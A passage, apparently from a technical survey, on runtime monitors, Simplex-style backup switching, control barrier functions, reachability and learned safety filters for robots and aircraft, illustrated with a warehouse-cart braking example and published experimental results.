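|---|---|---|
| F-16, minimum altitude | 96 | 100 |
| Car trained by imitation, maximum drift | 95 | 99 |
| Car trained by imitation, recovery from drift | 98 | 99 |
| Car with safety-constrained controller, maximum drift | 95 | 100 |
| Car with safety-constrained controller, recovery from drift | 92 | 98 |

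These results agree with the theory, since 92 is within chance variation of 95. However, the last column also counts runs that the monitor did not clear, so it does not show how many good runs would have caused a false alarm, a number the guarantee does not limit.

The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because it means only that, on average, at most 5% of all runs receive clearance and then break the rule. If one run in 100 breaks the rule, a monitor that cleared every run would meet that limit. Stricter limits need more data, and for a limit of one run in 100,000, the method needs at least 99,999 calibration runs to produce a finite margin.

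Lindemann and colleagues also tried a second method, which places an error margin around every forecast position and assumes the worst case within it. This shows which part of a rule is at risk of being broken, but it divides the permitted 5% among all the steps of the forecast. Each of the F-16's 200 steps gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. They had 5,680 runs for the aircraft but only 200 for each of the car's controllers, where they used only the first method.

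Both methods assume that the calibration runs come from the same conditions as the runs in service. A retrained policy or a new warehouse breaks that assumption, and *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) extends the approach to such changes. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) addresses situations that can unfold in several ways, as when a person may step left or right. The 5% applies to a check at one fixed moment, but a robot's monitor repeats the check many times in a run and could be wrong each time. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) applies rule monitoring to camera images and reports separate results for calibration at a random moment and over a whole episode.

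### Monitors on aircraft

Much of the practical experience comes from unmanned aircraft, where a monitor must either share a small computer with the flight software or run on separate hardware. NASA uses Copilot, a language in which engineers describe a monitor as a set of data streams, such as a temperature reading and its average over the last five samples. A compiler turns the description into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory and contains no loops. When a condition becomes true, the code calls a function the engineers wrote, for example to alert the pilot.

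Scott and colleagues report that monitors written in Copilot have flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where they warned in advance of dangerous changes of flight mode, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The researchers measured memory use and ran randomised tests as evidence that the monitors needed only limited time and memory and would not crash. They also used a program that proves that each monitor's compiled C code behaves as its Copilot description requires. For the well-clear monitor, the main proof took less than a second.

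During its development, this program exposed several faults in Copilot's compiler. The compiled code for one function, which returns the sign of a number, gave 1 for an input of 0 when it should have given 0. A rule that used this function to find a robot's direction of travel would have treated a stationary robot as moving forward. The developers have since fixed the faults.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, put the monitor on separate hardware instead. RTLola is another stream language, with built-in support for averages and counts over periods of real time. Their monitor for an unmanned helicopter at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. It takes its data from the helicopter's existing flight logger, so it uses none of the flight computer's processor time or memory. They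 report the cost of each of its three sets of rules:

| Rules | Memory (bits) | Power when idle (W) | Peak power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside a permitted area | 2,853 | 0.149 | 1.871 |
| Check that sensor readings are plausible | 4,792 | 0.156 | 2.085 |
| Compare GPS with the motion sensor | 3,441 | 0.150 | 1.911 |

The largest of these needs about 600 bytes of memory. A Raspberry Pi, a common small computer, draws between 2.1 and 6.4 W at its peak. The boundary rule checks the helicopter's path against all twelve sides of the permitted area at once. When the team replayed the log of an earlier mission, the rule detected all twelve crossings. A replay cannot show what happens when a monitor intervenes, and the helicopter had not yet flown with the monitor when the team wrote the paper.

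R2U2, an earlier hardware monitor for unmanned aircraft, uses a logic close to signal temporal logic (STL). *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) instead adds monitoring code to the aircraft's software, so the monitor can read the internal state of the software's components. This helps it detect errors before they affect the aircraft's motion, but the monitor then depends on the same computer as the software it checks.

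### Wrong estimates and incomplete rules

A monitor applies its rule to measurements, which can be wrong. Baumeister and colleagues pushed an aircraft by hand around an enclosed yard, where its GPS receiver reported speeds that were off by up to 1.5 m/s, mainly because the surrounding walls reflected the satellite signals. Replaying the data triggered 113 alarms from the rules for GPS readings and another 36 from the comparison with the motion sensor. Many of these alarms shared a cause, such as too few satellites in range.

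When a monitor compares sensors, small measurement errors can trigger an alarm. In a simplified version of the RTLola rules, the monitor calculates the aircraft's position from its acceleration and raises an alarm if this differs from the GPS position by more than 0.5 m. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 m/s² too high would cause that difference after ten seconds, even with perfect GPS. The full version compares velocities averaged over ten seconds, which reduces the effect of noise.

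Engineers who know the largest possible error can allow for it by requiring a minimum robustness value. Suppose the cart's distance sensor can be wrong by 0.2 m. When the last reading was 0.8 m, the true distance could have been 0.6 m, which still satisfies the rule. But at 2 m/s the cart travels another 0.2 m before the next reading, so it could be 0.4 m from the person and break the rule before any reading shows a violation. Ruling this out requires a margin of at least 0.4 m.

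No margin helps if the perception software misses the person altogether, because a rule about every detected person holds automatically when there is none.

The rule can also be incomplete. Once the latch has closed, the monitor built above returns a final verdict of true and stops. If the latch springs open halfway down the aisle, the cart drives on with a loose load and the monitor does not react, even though it implements its formula correctly. A better formula is G(driving → latched), which requires the latch to be closed whenever the cart is driving. The monitor for this formula can never return true, because the latch could still open later, so it has to keep running until the delivery ends.

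Scott and colleagues call a monitor verified if its code matches the written rule and validated if the rule captures what its designers intended. Their proofs cover only verification. On another NASA project, described in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020), engineers entered each requirement in fixed fields, such as the component it concerns and the flight mode in which it applies, before writing it as a Copilot monitor. The flight mode field prompts engineers to consider when a rule should hold, which is what the first latch rule gets wrong.

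Engineers can also run a draft rule on recorded missions, for example with RTLola's tools, to check whether it raises alarms on good runs or misses known incidents. This check is less useful for a hazard that has never occurred, because the recordings contain no example of it and engineers may not have thought to write a rule for it.

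## Switching to a backup controller in time

The backup controller can prevent a violation only if it takes over while it can still stop the cart. If it takes over too early, the cart keeps stopping for people it would have avoided anyway.

### The Simplex architecture

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, treat the policy, the backup, the monitor and the decision logic of the Simplex architecture as separate functions, although several of them may run on the same computer. The safety guarantee requires something different of each:

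| Part | What engineers must show |
|---|---|
| Learned policy | Nothing about the commands, but its faults must not disturb the other parts |
| Backup controller | It avoids every forbidden state from any state in which it may take over, using the robot's real brakes and motors |
| Monitor | It never accepts a command that leads to an unrecoverable state |
| Decision logic | It passes the backup's command to the actuators whenever the monitor rejects the policy's, and does so on time |

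Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the policy, because the proof does not depend on the policy's commands. A company could retrain the cart's policy every week and keep the proof, as long as the brakes, the sensors and the weight of the loads stay the same.

A robot can obey the rule and still be in an unrecoverable state, like the cart at full speed 0.6 m from a person. Checking whether the next state is permitted is therefore not enough, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*.

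The monitor can reject a harmless command without breaking the guarantee, though the cart then stops unnecessarily.

### The cart's switching distance

The cart's backup controller only has to brake, so a short calculation gives the distance at which it must take over. In the worst case, the cart is moving at its top speed of 2 m/s towards a person who is standing still:

1. The monitor reads the distance every 0.1 s. A reading just above the switching distance leaves the policy in control, and the cart travels 0.2 m before the next reading.
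2. The next reading triggers the brake command. The brakes take 0.2 s to act, and the cart travels another 0.4 m in that time.
3. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which is 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 m.
4. At least 0.5 m must remain between the cart and the person.

The switching distance is therefore 0.5 m + 2 m/s × 0.3 s + 1.0 m = 2.1 m. If the monitor switched only at a reading of 0.5 m, the cart would cover 0.4 m before the brakes acted and would hit the person at about 1.9 m/s.

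For other speeds, the distance is 0.5 + 0.3v + v²/4, which gives 1.05 m at 1 m/s. This assumes the cart doesn't speed up before the brakes act. The assumption holds at top speed, but at lower speeds the monitor has to use the highest speed the cart could reach by then.

### Assumptions about other people

Now suppose the person is walking towards the cart at 1.6 m/s. The cart takes 0.3 s to start slowing and another second to stop. In those 1.3 s the person covers 2.08 m, so the switching distance rises to 4.18 m. A cart that still switched at 2.1 m would be moving at about 1.4 m/s when it reached the person.

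The rule also has to change. No braking distance can prevent the person from walking within 0.5 m of the cart after it has stopped. The cart can, however, follow a rule that it must not move while anyone is within 0.5 m.

If the designers also allow for someone running at 3 m/s, the distance becomes 6 m, and the cart would hardly move in a busy aisle. They therefore have to choose a maximum speed for people, and the guarantee covers only people who stay below it. They also have to allow for people hidden from the cart's sensors. If someone may walk out from behind a shelf 2 m ahead, the cart cannot switch at 4.18 m, because its sensors cannot detect the person yet. It has to approach the shelf at just under 0.8 m/s, the speed at which 2 m is enough.

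Self-driving cars have the same problem at higher speeds. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, proposes checking each planned trajectory while the car is driving, allowing for uncertain measurements and other road users' future movements. The check considers only movements that traffic law permits. According to Inverse, an online magazine, Pek claims complete safety only in this legal sense, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who deliberately drives into traffic. A warehouse could ban running, but the cart's safety would then depend on people obeying the ban.

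### Calculating recoverable states in advance

The cart's formula defines a set of recoverable states that engineers can calculate before the robot starts work, so the monitor only has to compare two numbers during operation. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same braking formula for a rover that drives among obstacles.

Few robots allow such a short calculation. The state of an arm with seven joints includes seven angles and seven speeds, so the recoverable states form a region in a 14-dimensional space. Hobbs and colleagues explain that methods for finding such regions generally scale poorly to complex systems, and that the results may be much smaller than the true regions. If the monitor uses a region that is too small, the robot is still safe, but the backup takes over more often than necessary. Engineers must also repeat the calculation when the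 robot or its surroundings change.

### Checking a fresh plan in every cycle

A computer on the robot can test one state at a time instead of calculating the whole region. In each cycle, it simulates the robot carrying out the proposed command and the backup controller then taking over. The simulation must be finite, so it has to end in a state where the robot can safely remain. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a ground vehicle at rest, an aeroplane flying in circles and a spacecraft in a safe orbit.

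Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, develop a method of this kind. The following steps adapt it to the cart:

1. The policy, or a planner based on it, supplies the motion it intends for the next few seconds.
2. The program builds a candidate plan, which follows the intended motion up to some moment and then brakes to a standstill.
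3. It checks that the whole candidate stays within the space that the sensors have shown to be free. The space behind a pallet does not count as free.
4. If the candidate passes, it replaces the plan that the cart is carrying out. Otherwise, the cart continues with its present plan.

The program can try many moments for the switch and choose the best one that passes. Searching over a single number, the switch time, takes much less computation than searching over all possible motions. Agrawal and Panagou report nearly optimal plans for a formation of aircraft avoiding several danger zones, found in 1% of the time a general optimiser needed.

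The proof that the robot stays safe is by induction, like the one for recoverable states, but it uses verified plans instead. The robot starts with a verified plan, such as standing still. In each cycle, it either adopts another verified plan or carries out the next step of its current one, and the rest of a safe plan is also safe.

For example, the cart's plan may be to follow the policy for one more cycle and then brake. In the next cycle, the policy commands the cart to speed up towards a person, and no plan that begins with this command passes the check. The cart therefore follows its existing plan and brakes.

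The induction does not depend on how the plans were produced. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that the backup controller does not need verification either and could even be a neural network, so they call their version Black-Box Simplex. The program that checks and stores the plans does need verification, as does its model of the robot.

A program that rejected every new plan would be safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the policy keeps control throughout if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the backup controller always finds such a plan, and the check accepts every safe plan.

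### Black-Box Simplex in simulation

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated robots that start on a circle and have to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers plan by numerical optimisation, and the researchers made them unreliable by cutting the optimisation short. In a run with seven robots, the backup controller proposed paths that would have crossed. The program rejected the proposal and used the plan from the previous step, which kept the robots apart. In a harder run with 12 robots, it rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

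For their other case study, Mehmood and colleagues simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup controller consisted of neural networks trained to imitate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system expects one other aircraft, and the researchers used it with up to 14. They set the required separation at 1,500 feet, or about 457 m:

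| Number of aircraft | Smallest separation with the networks alone (feet) | Smallest separation with Black-Box Simplex (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but caused larger detours than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their intended straight lines.

The program predicted each plan with the same aircraft model that the simulation used, so these tests show only that the logic works when the predictions are right. With real aircraft, gusts of wind would cause prediction errors larger than the half-foot margin.

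### Needless interventions

Checking a backup plan can make a robot too cautious. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares gatekeeper with an earlier method, Model Predictive Shielding. In each cycle, Model Predictive Shielding tests only one plan, in which the backup takes over after a single step. If that plan fails the test, the backup takes over at once, even if the robot could have safely continued for a few seconds before switching.

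In one simulation comparing gatekeeper with the earlier Model Predictive Shielding, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to get through a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passed through it at 3 m/s, and the only shelter was a pocket in the side wall, so the backup controller drove the robot there. With Model Predictive Shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the end of the hallway. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once and then reached the end. Averaged over five trials, the main controller was in charge 55.3% of the time with Model Predictive Shielding and 87.5% with gatekeeper.

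In a highway simulation, the car's own lane was clear, but the backup manoeuvre was a change to another lane with a moving vehicle in between. Model Predictive Shielding triggered needless lane changes and left the main controller in control only 67.5% of the time, compared with 100% for gatekeeper.

The improvement depends on looking far ahead. In the hallway, gatekeeper evaluated switch times up to ten seconds ahead, which requires a good forecast of the obstacle's movement over that period. Nobody can forecast a warehouse worker's movements that well, and Kim and colleagues note that with a short horizon gatekeeper behaves almost like the earlier method. A better backup manoeuvre would improve both methods.

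### Returning control to the policy

Phan and colleagues observe that in the traditional Simplex approach, the backup stays in control forever once it has taken over. For the cart, one person crossing the aisle would end the delivery. Returning control as soon as the state passes the monitor's test again can cause rapid switching back and forth, known as chatter.

Suppose the monitor triggers the brakes when the cart is 2.05 m from a standing person. When the cart has slowed to 0.5 m/s, it is 0.71 m away, the distance the formula requires at that speed, so the policy regains control. If the policy speeds up, the monitor soon triggers the brakes again, and the cart approaches the person in a series of jerks. This doesn't break the rule, but it wears out the brakes and may make the load fall off.

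As a remedy, Hobbs and colleagues describe a latched design, in which the backup stays in control until a separate release condition holds, such as a fixed time passing or a human operator approving the return. Phan and colleagues propose two automatic conditions. The decision logic can simulate the policy for a set number of steps and return control only if the monitor would accept every command, or it can wait until the state is well away from the switching boundary. In the second case, the cart might brake at 2.1 m but return control only when the aisle is clear for 4 m. The exact values made little difference in Phan and colleagues' experiments, and they don't affect safety because the monitor still checks every command after the return.

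If the policy has not changed, it may repeat its mistake. In the design by Phan and colleagues, the policy keeps proposing commands while the backup controls the robot. A simulation predicts where each command would have led, and reinforcement learning penalises those that would have led to an unrecoverable state.

Phan and colleagues compared ways to train on such mistakes, using a simulated pendulum that a controller has to balance upright. They trained some policies on the backup's corrections, replacing each unrecoverable command with the backup's command. They trained others on the policies' own unrecoverable commands, with a penalty. Each policy trained for a million steps and was then tested from the same 1,000 random starting states. The policies trained on corrections produced at least one unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained with penalties produced none.

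After such retraining, engineers need to measure the robot's success rate again, because the policy could be avoiding interventions by doing less of its task.

### Automatic recovery in the F-16

The F-16 fighter has a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), to protect its human pilot. Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database and starts the recovery at the last instant.

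Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The system is also on the F-35, and Air Force technicians were still servicing F-16 units in March 2026, as Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows.

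Its designers required it first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and only third to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said in a study that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, losing all of its protection.

To define a needless intervention, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and then rate their timing and anxiety. From the results, the designers decided that an intervention is not needless if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

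The saves show that switching at the last moment can work outside the laboratory, and the unconscious student clearly needed it. But the counts leave out failed recoveries and needless interventions, so they do not give a failure rate. AFRL states that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Even if that is right, the system would fail to prevent one such crash in 50, while the earlier cart calculation assumed one failure in 100,000 dangerous situations.

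Auto GCAS also relies on the pilot to keep flying if one of its supporting subsystems fails. It must not start a recovery in that case, because bad data could make it pull the aircraft into the ground. A warehouse cart has no pilot, so if its distance sensor fails, the backup should brake immediately.

### Several backups and a taxiing aircraft

An aircraft may need protection from several hazards at once. Auto ACAS, a related system that prevents mid-air collisions, chooses among nine manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe a common approach in which the system waits until only one manoeuvre would still work, then carries it out.

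Separate backups can conflict, for example when the way to avoid another aircraft leads towards the ground. A combined system, Auto ICAS, accounts for both hazards when it selects a manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Designers can instead keep the backups separate and rank the hazards. Such a system might cross a no-fly boundary to avoid the ground, so its designers have to decide in advance which rules it may break.

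An early example for learned components is TaxiNet, a neural network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. In 2020, Darren Cofer and colleagues demonstrated a runtime assurance design for it with several different monitors. Like the cart, an aircraft on the ground can usually stop safely, so providing a backup is easier than detecting that the network's estimate is wrong, since a drifting aircraft may appear to be on the centreline.

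*Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) includes a hardware experiment in which a single quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) used gatekeeper to explore an unknown environment. The experiment shows that the check can run on a real robot, but a test with one drone is not enough to estimate how often such a system would fail.

### Wrong measurements, wrong models and missed deadlines

The calculation for the cart is correct only if its inputs are accurate. If the distance sensor reads 0.2 m too long, the cart stops 0.3 m from a standing person instead of 0.5 m. If the cart is moving at 2 m/s but measures its speed as 1.8 m/s, it will use a switching distance of 1.85 m, which is 0.25 m too short. Designers can add a margin for the largest expected errors to the switching distance, but the cart will then stop more often.

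A wrong model can do more damage. On a wet floor that halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², the cart needs 2 m to brake. If it still switches at 2.1 m, it has only 1.5 m left when the brakes take effect, and it hits the person at 1 m/s even though the monitor and the backup both worked as specified.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) reports an experiment in which a real quadrotor faced a disturbance that its model did not include. About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan that blew at the drone from the side, more strongly near the ground. The drone struck the ground repeatedly when the system did not check its model. When the system checked the model against the drone's behaviour during the flight, the safe controller kept the drone off the ground throughout the experiment.

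If engineers know how large the errors can be, the program can check all the states the robot might reach instead of a single predicted path. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots whose positions and velocities were uncertain. Each check took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop, or 2 milliseconds when random disturbances could also push the robots at every step. The stored commands do not correct for errors, so the range of possible positions widens over time, and longer plans are more likely to fail the check even when the robot would have been safe.

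Missed deadlines also leave the cart less distance in which to stop. Each extra 0.1 s before the brake command brings it 0.2 m closer to a standing person and 0.36 m closer to one walking towards it. A stored plan solves part of this problem, because the robot can follow it while a new check is running. In Black-Box Simplex, the program abandons a check that takes too long and continues with the stored plan.

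This works only if the program that carries out the plan is still running. If a fault in the policy crashes the whole computer, the motors may keep following their last command. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that they cannot crash the operating system the safety functions use. The cart could also have spring-applied brakes that engage when a regular signal from the computer stops. The switching distance then has to include how far the cart travels before the missing signal is detected.

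## Filters that correct a policy's actions

When the cart's backup controller takes over, it discards the policy's whole command, even if driving slightly slower would have been enough. A safety filter keeps as much of the command as it can. For Hobbs and colleagues, such a filter must keep the robot safe and, within that limit, keep the executed command as close as possible to the proposed one. Engineers usually measure closeness by the size of the difference between the two commands.

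Suppose a robot arm is moving its gripper past a glass straight ahead, and the filter limits the gripper's approach speed to 0.1 m/s. The policy commands 0.3 m/s forward and 0.2 m/s to the left. The filter replaces this with the nearest permitted command, 0.1 m/s forward and 0.2 m/s to the left, so the gripper keeps moving around the glass. Switching to a backup controller would stop the arm.

### A control barrier function for the cart

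To decide which commands to allow, the filter needs a number for how much room the robot has left. For the cart, ignoring delays, this can be

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b),

where d is the distance to a standing person, v the cart's speed and b its braking deceleration of 2 m/s². If the cart braked fully from now on, it would stop with h metres to spare. At d = 2.5 m and v = 2 m/s, h is 2.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1 m.

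A control barrier function is a function of this type, used with a limit on how fast it may fall. The rate at which h falls may not exceed γh, where γ is a positive constant the designers choose. While h is large, the limit hardly restricts the cart. As h shrinks, the limit tightens, and at h = 0 it allows no further fall. Even if h always falls as fast as the limit allows, it decays exponentially and never drops below zero.

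The limit translates into a limit on acceleration:

1. The distance d falls at the rate v.
2. If the cart accelerates at a, its braking distance v²/(2b) grows at the rate va/b.
3. So h changes at the rate −v − va/b, which must be at least −γh.
4. Dividing by v and rearranging gives a ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

In the example, γ = 1 gives 2 × (1/2 − 1) = −1, so the cart must brake at 1 m/s² or harder. If the policy outputs a positive acceleration, the filter changes it to −1 m/s². The filter leaves a command of −1.5 m/s² unchanged. With γ = 2, the limit is 0, and the cart may keep its speed for the moment.

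| γ (per second) | Limit on acceleration at 2.5 m and 2 m/s | Distance at which a cart at 2 m/s has to start slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 m/s² | 5.5 m |
| 1 | −1 m/s² | 3.5 m |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 m |
| 10 | 8 m/s², more than the policy would ask for | 1.7 m |

A small γ makes the cart brake early and gently, which leaves room for measurement errors but slows it down for people it would have avoided anyway. With a large γ, the filter acts almost like a switch that would brake fully at 1.5 m if there were no delays. In theory, any positive γ is safe if the filter corrects commands continuously, but the cart receives a new command only every 0.1 s. With γ = 10, the condition would let h fall to zero in one cycle, so γ has to stay well below 10.

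For a robot with several motors, the filter has to search for the nearest permitted command. In *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the filter takes the policy's action a and finds the action ã that minimises ½‖ã − a‖² while keeping the rate of change of h plus α(h) at or above zero. For the cart, α(h) is γh. Because the condition is linear in the action, this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

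### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The formula for h relies on knowing that the cart's best response is to brake. For an arm that could stop, retreat or lift its load, the best response may differ from state to state. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates it. The designers supply only a margin ℓ(s), which is negative when state s is forbidden, such as d − 0.5 for the cart. The method then finds a value V(s) for every state that satisfies

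V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) },

where f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from s onwards if it always acts as safely as possible. If V(s) is negative, the robot will reach a forbidden state whatever it does. For the cart, V and h are the same function, provided that braking is its only way to avoid the person.

A program can start with V = ℓ and apply the formula to every state repeatedly, looking one step further ahead each time, until the values stop changing. This is impractical when many quantities describe the state. With 100 values for each quantity, the cart's distance and speed give 10,000 states, but the 14 quantities that describe a seven-joint arm give 10^28, far more than any computer can store.

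### Shielding discrete decisions

Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) proposed shielding for decisions with a short list of options, such as whether to enter an aisle. Shielding applies a similar backward calculation to a rule in temporal logic and a simplified, finite-state model of the surroundings.

Suppose the cart uses one unit of battery charge for each step it moves along an aisle or waits, and the only charger is at the entrance. The cart must never run out of charge anywhere else. The program first marks every state in which the cart has run out away from the charger. It then marks every state where each available choice leads to a marked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the unmarked states, the cart has enough charge to get back. When the cart is three steps from the charger with four units left, the shield lets it wait or turn back. The shield does not let it go one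 step further, because it would then be four steps away with three units.

The calculation assumes the worst case that the model allows for the cart's surroundings. If another vehicle could block the way back for two steps, the cart would need two more units.

### Barriers around objects on a table

A filter for a VLA also has to find out which objects the robot must avoid. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, built one for π0.5 that works as follows:

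1. At the start, a vision-language model names the hazard, and a detector finds it in the camera images.
2. The program uses depth measurements to enclose the hazard in an ellipsoid. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm.
3. Every five control steps, image tracking moves the hazard's ellipsoid along with the object.
4. In every control step, the filter finds the command nearest to the policy's that satisfies the barrier condition for all five parts of the arm. On a laptop processor, this took 2.2 ms or less in 99% of steps.

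In simulations with stationary and moving hazards, the filter reduced collisions from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27%, counting any disturbance of the hazard by more than 1 mm as a collision. The share of episodes in which the robot finished its task without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. Recorded contacts between robot and hazard fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. A small real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It finished its task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

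Some collisions still occurred with the filter, although barrier function theory guarantees none. Perception errors explain only a small part of them. When the hazard moved 30 cm away during the task, the collision rate was 22.44% with camera tracking and still 18.43% when the filter received the hazard's exact shape and motion. The proof assumes that the hazard is fixed, that correction is continuous and that the arm moves as modelled. In the experiment, the hazard moved, each command lasted 0.05 s, and the filter only approximated the motion of the arm's links. It also had no ellipsoids for the elbow and upper arm. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

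A filter can also protect the wrong object. In six of 624 simulated episodes, the filter did so because the vision-language model gave a plausible but incorrect name.

A filter that corrects one action at a time ignores the rest of the action chunk. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier conditions while the VLA is generating its actions. It reports 82.81% collision avoidance and 81.62% task success on the simulated benchmark SafeLIBERO, and an improvement over a filter that corrects single actions.

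### Filters that learn what is dangerous

Barriers of this type need a distance or some other measurable quantity, but nobody has a practical formula for when sweets will spill out of an open bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses learned components instead. Its world model consists of an encoder, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state, and a second network, which predicts how an action will change that state. A classifier trained on labelled images recognises latent states that show a failure. Reinforcement learning then approximates the Hamilton–Jacobi value function, using only futures that the world model predicts.

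During operation, the program predicts the latent state that the proposed action would produce. If that state's value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a learned fallback policy takes over. Its designers call this method a latent safety filter, although it switches between two policies.

In one simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In an unsafe run, the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The value function had already indicated at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, that the robot could no longer keep them from falling.

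Nakamura and colleagues also tested the method on a real Franka arm that lifted an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 spills. With a deliberately poor policy, the filter reduced the spill rate from 73.4% to 26.4% over 15 rollouts each, and only one sweet fell out in three of the four remaining spills. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 rollouts with or without the filter. The filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but did not prevent spills from M&M's bags, which are stiffer.

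World models can be badly wrong outside their training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show a simulated car heading into a forbidden region that was missing from the data. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and to treat strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions:

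| Filter | Failed | Finished safely | Neither | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Latent filter with disagreement check | 20% | 72% | 8% | 37.7% |

The check prevented a third of the failures that the plain latent filter let through, but with it the filter replaced about five times as many actions.

Enforcing a new rule normally requires training a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) removes this step by letting the user specify the rule at runtime with an image of the outcome to avoid, for example when an arm is sweeping small objects across a table.

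A learned model may detect danger without being able to tell which action is safe. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested this in simulation by having a VLA propose 16 action chunks from the same state and a filter pick a safe one. When the filter used an exact copy of the simulator to predict outcomes, the share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of policy and benchmark. Learned models did much worse. Given one safe and one unsafe case from anywhere in the data, the best of them rated the unsafe one as riskier 86.4% of the time, but a model given only the state, without the proposed action, also reached 86.4%. When both cases were proposals from the same state, the models given the proposals rated the unsafe one as riskier only 55.1% to 56.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

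### What remains of the proof

The cart's proof depends on its brakes and a distance measurement, whereas a latent filter depends on an encoder, a prediction, a classifier and a value function. Each of these can be wrong, and nobody yet knows how their errors combine. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation currently lacks formal assurances. Even an exact solution would protect the robot only from failures that its world model can represent.

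A filter can make errors because the encoder may discard details needed to judge whether an action is safe. If the encoder gives the same latent state to an image with a small obstacle and one without it, the filter has to treat both situations alike. It can then block an action that would hit the obstacle only by also blocking that action when the obstacle is absent.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this effect by grouping recorded actions with similar latent states. If 30 of 100 safe actions are in groups that also contain an unsafe action, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least those 30 to stop every unsafe action in the data. In the paper's simulated navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels mixed safe and unsafe actions least and led to the fewest needless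 refusals, though no encoder can recover information missing from the camera images.

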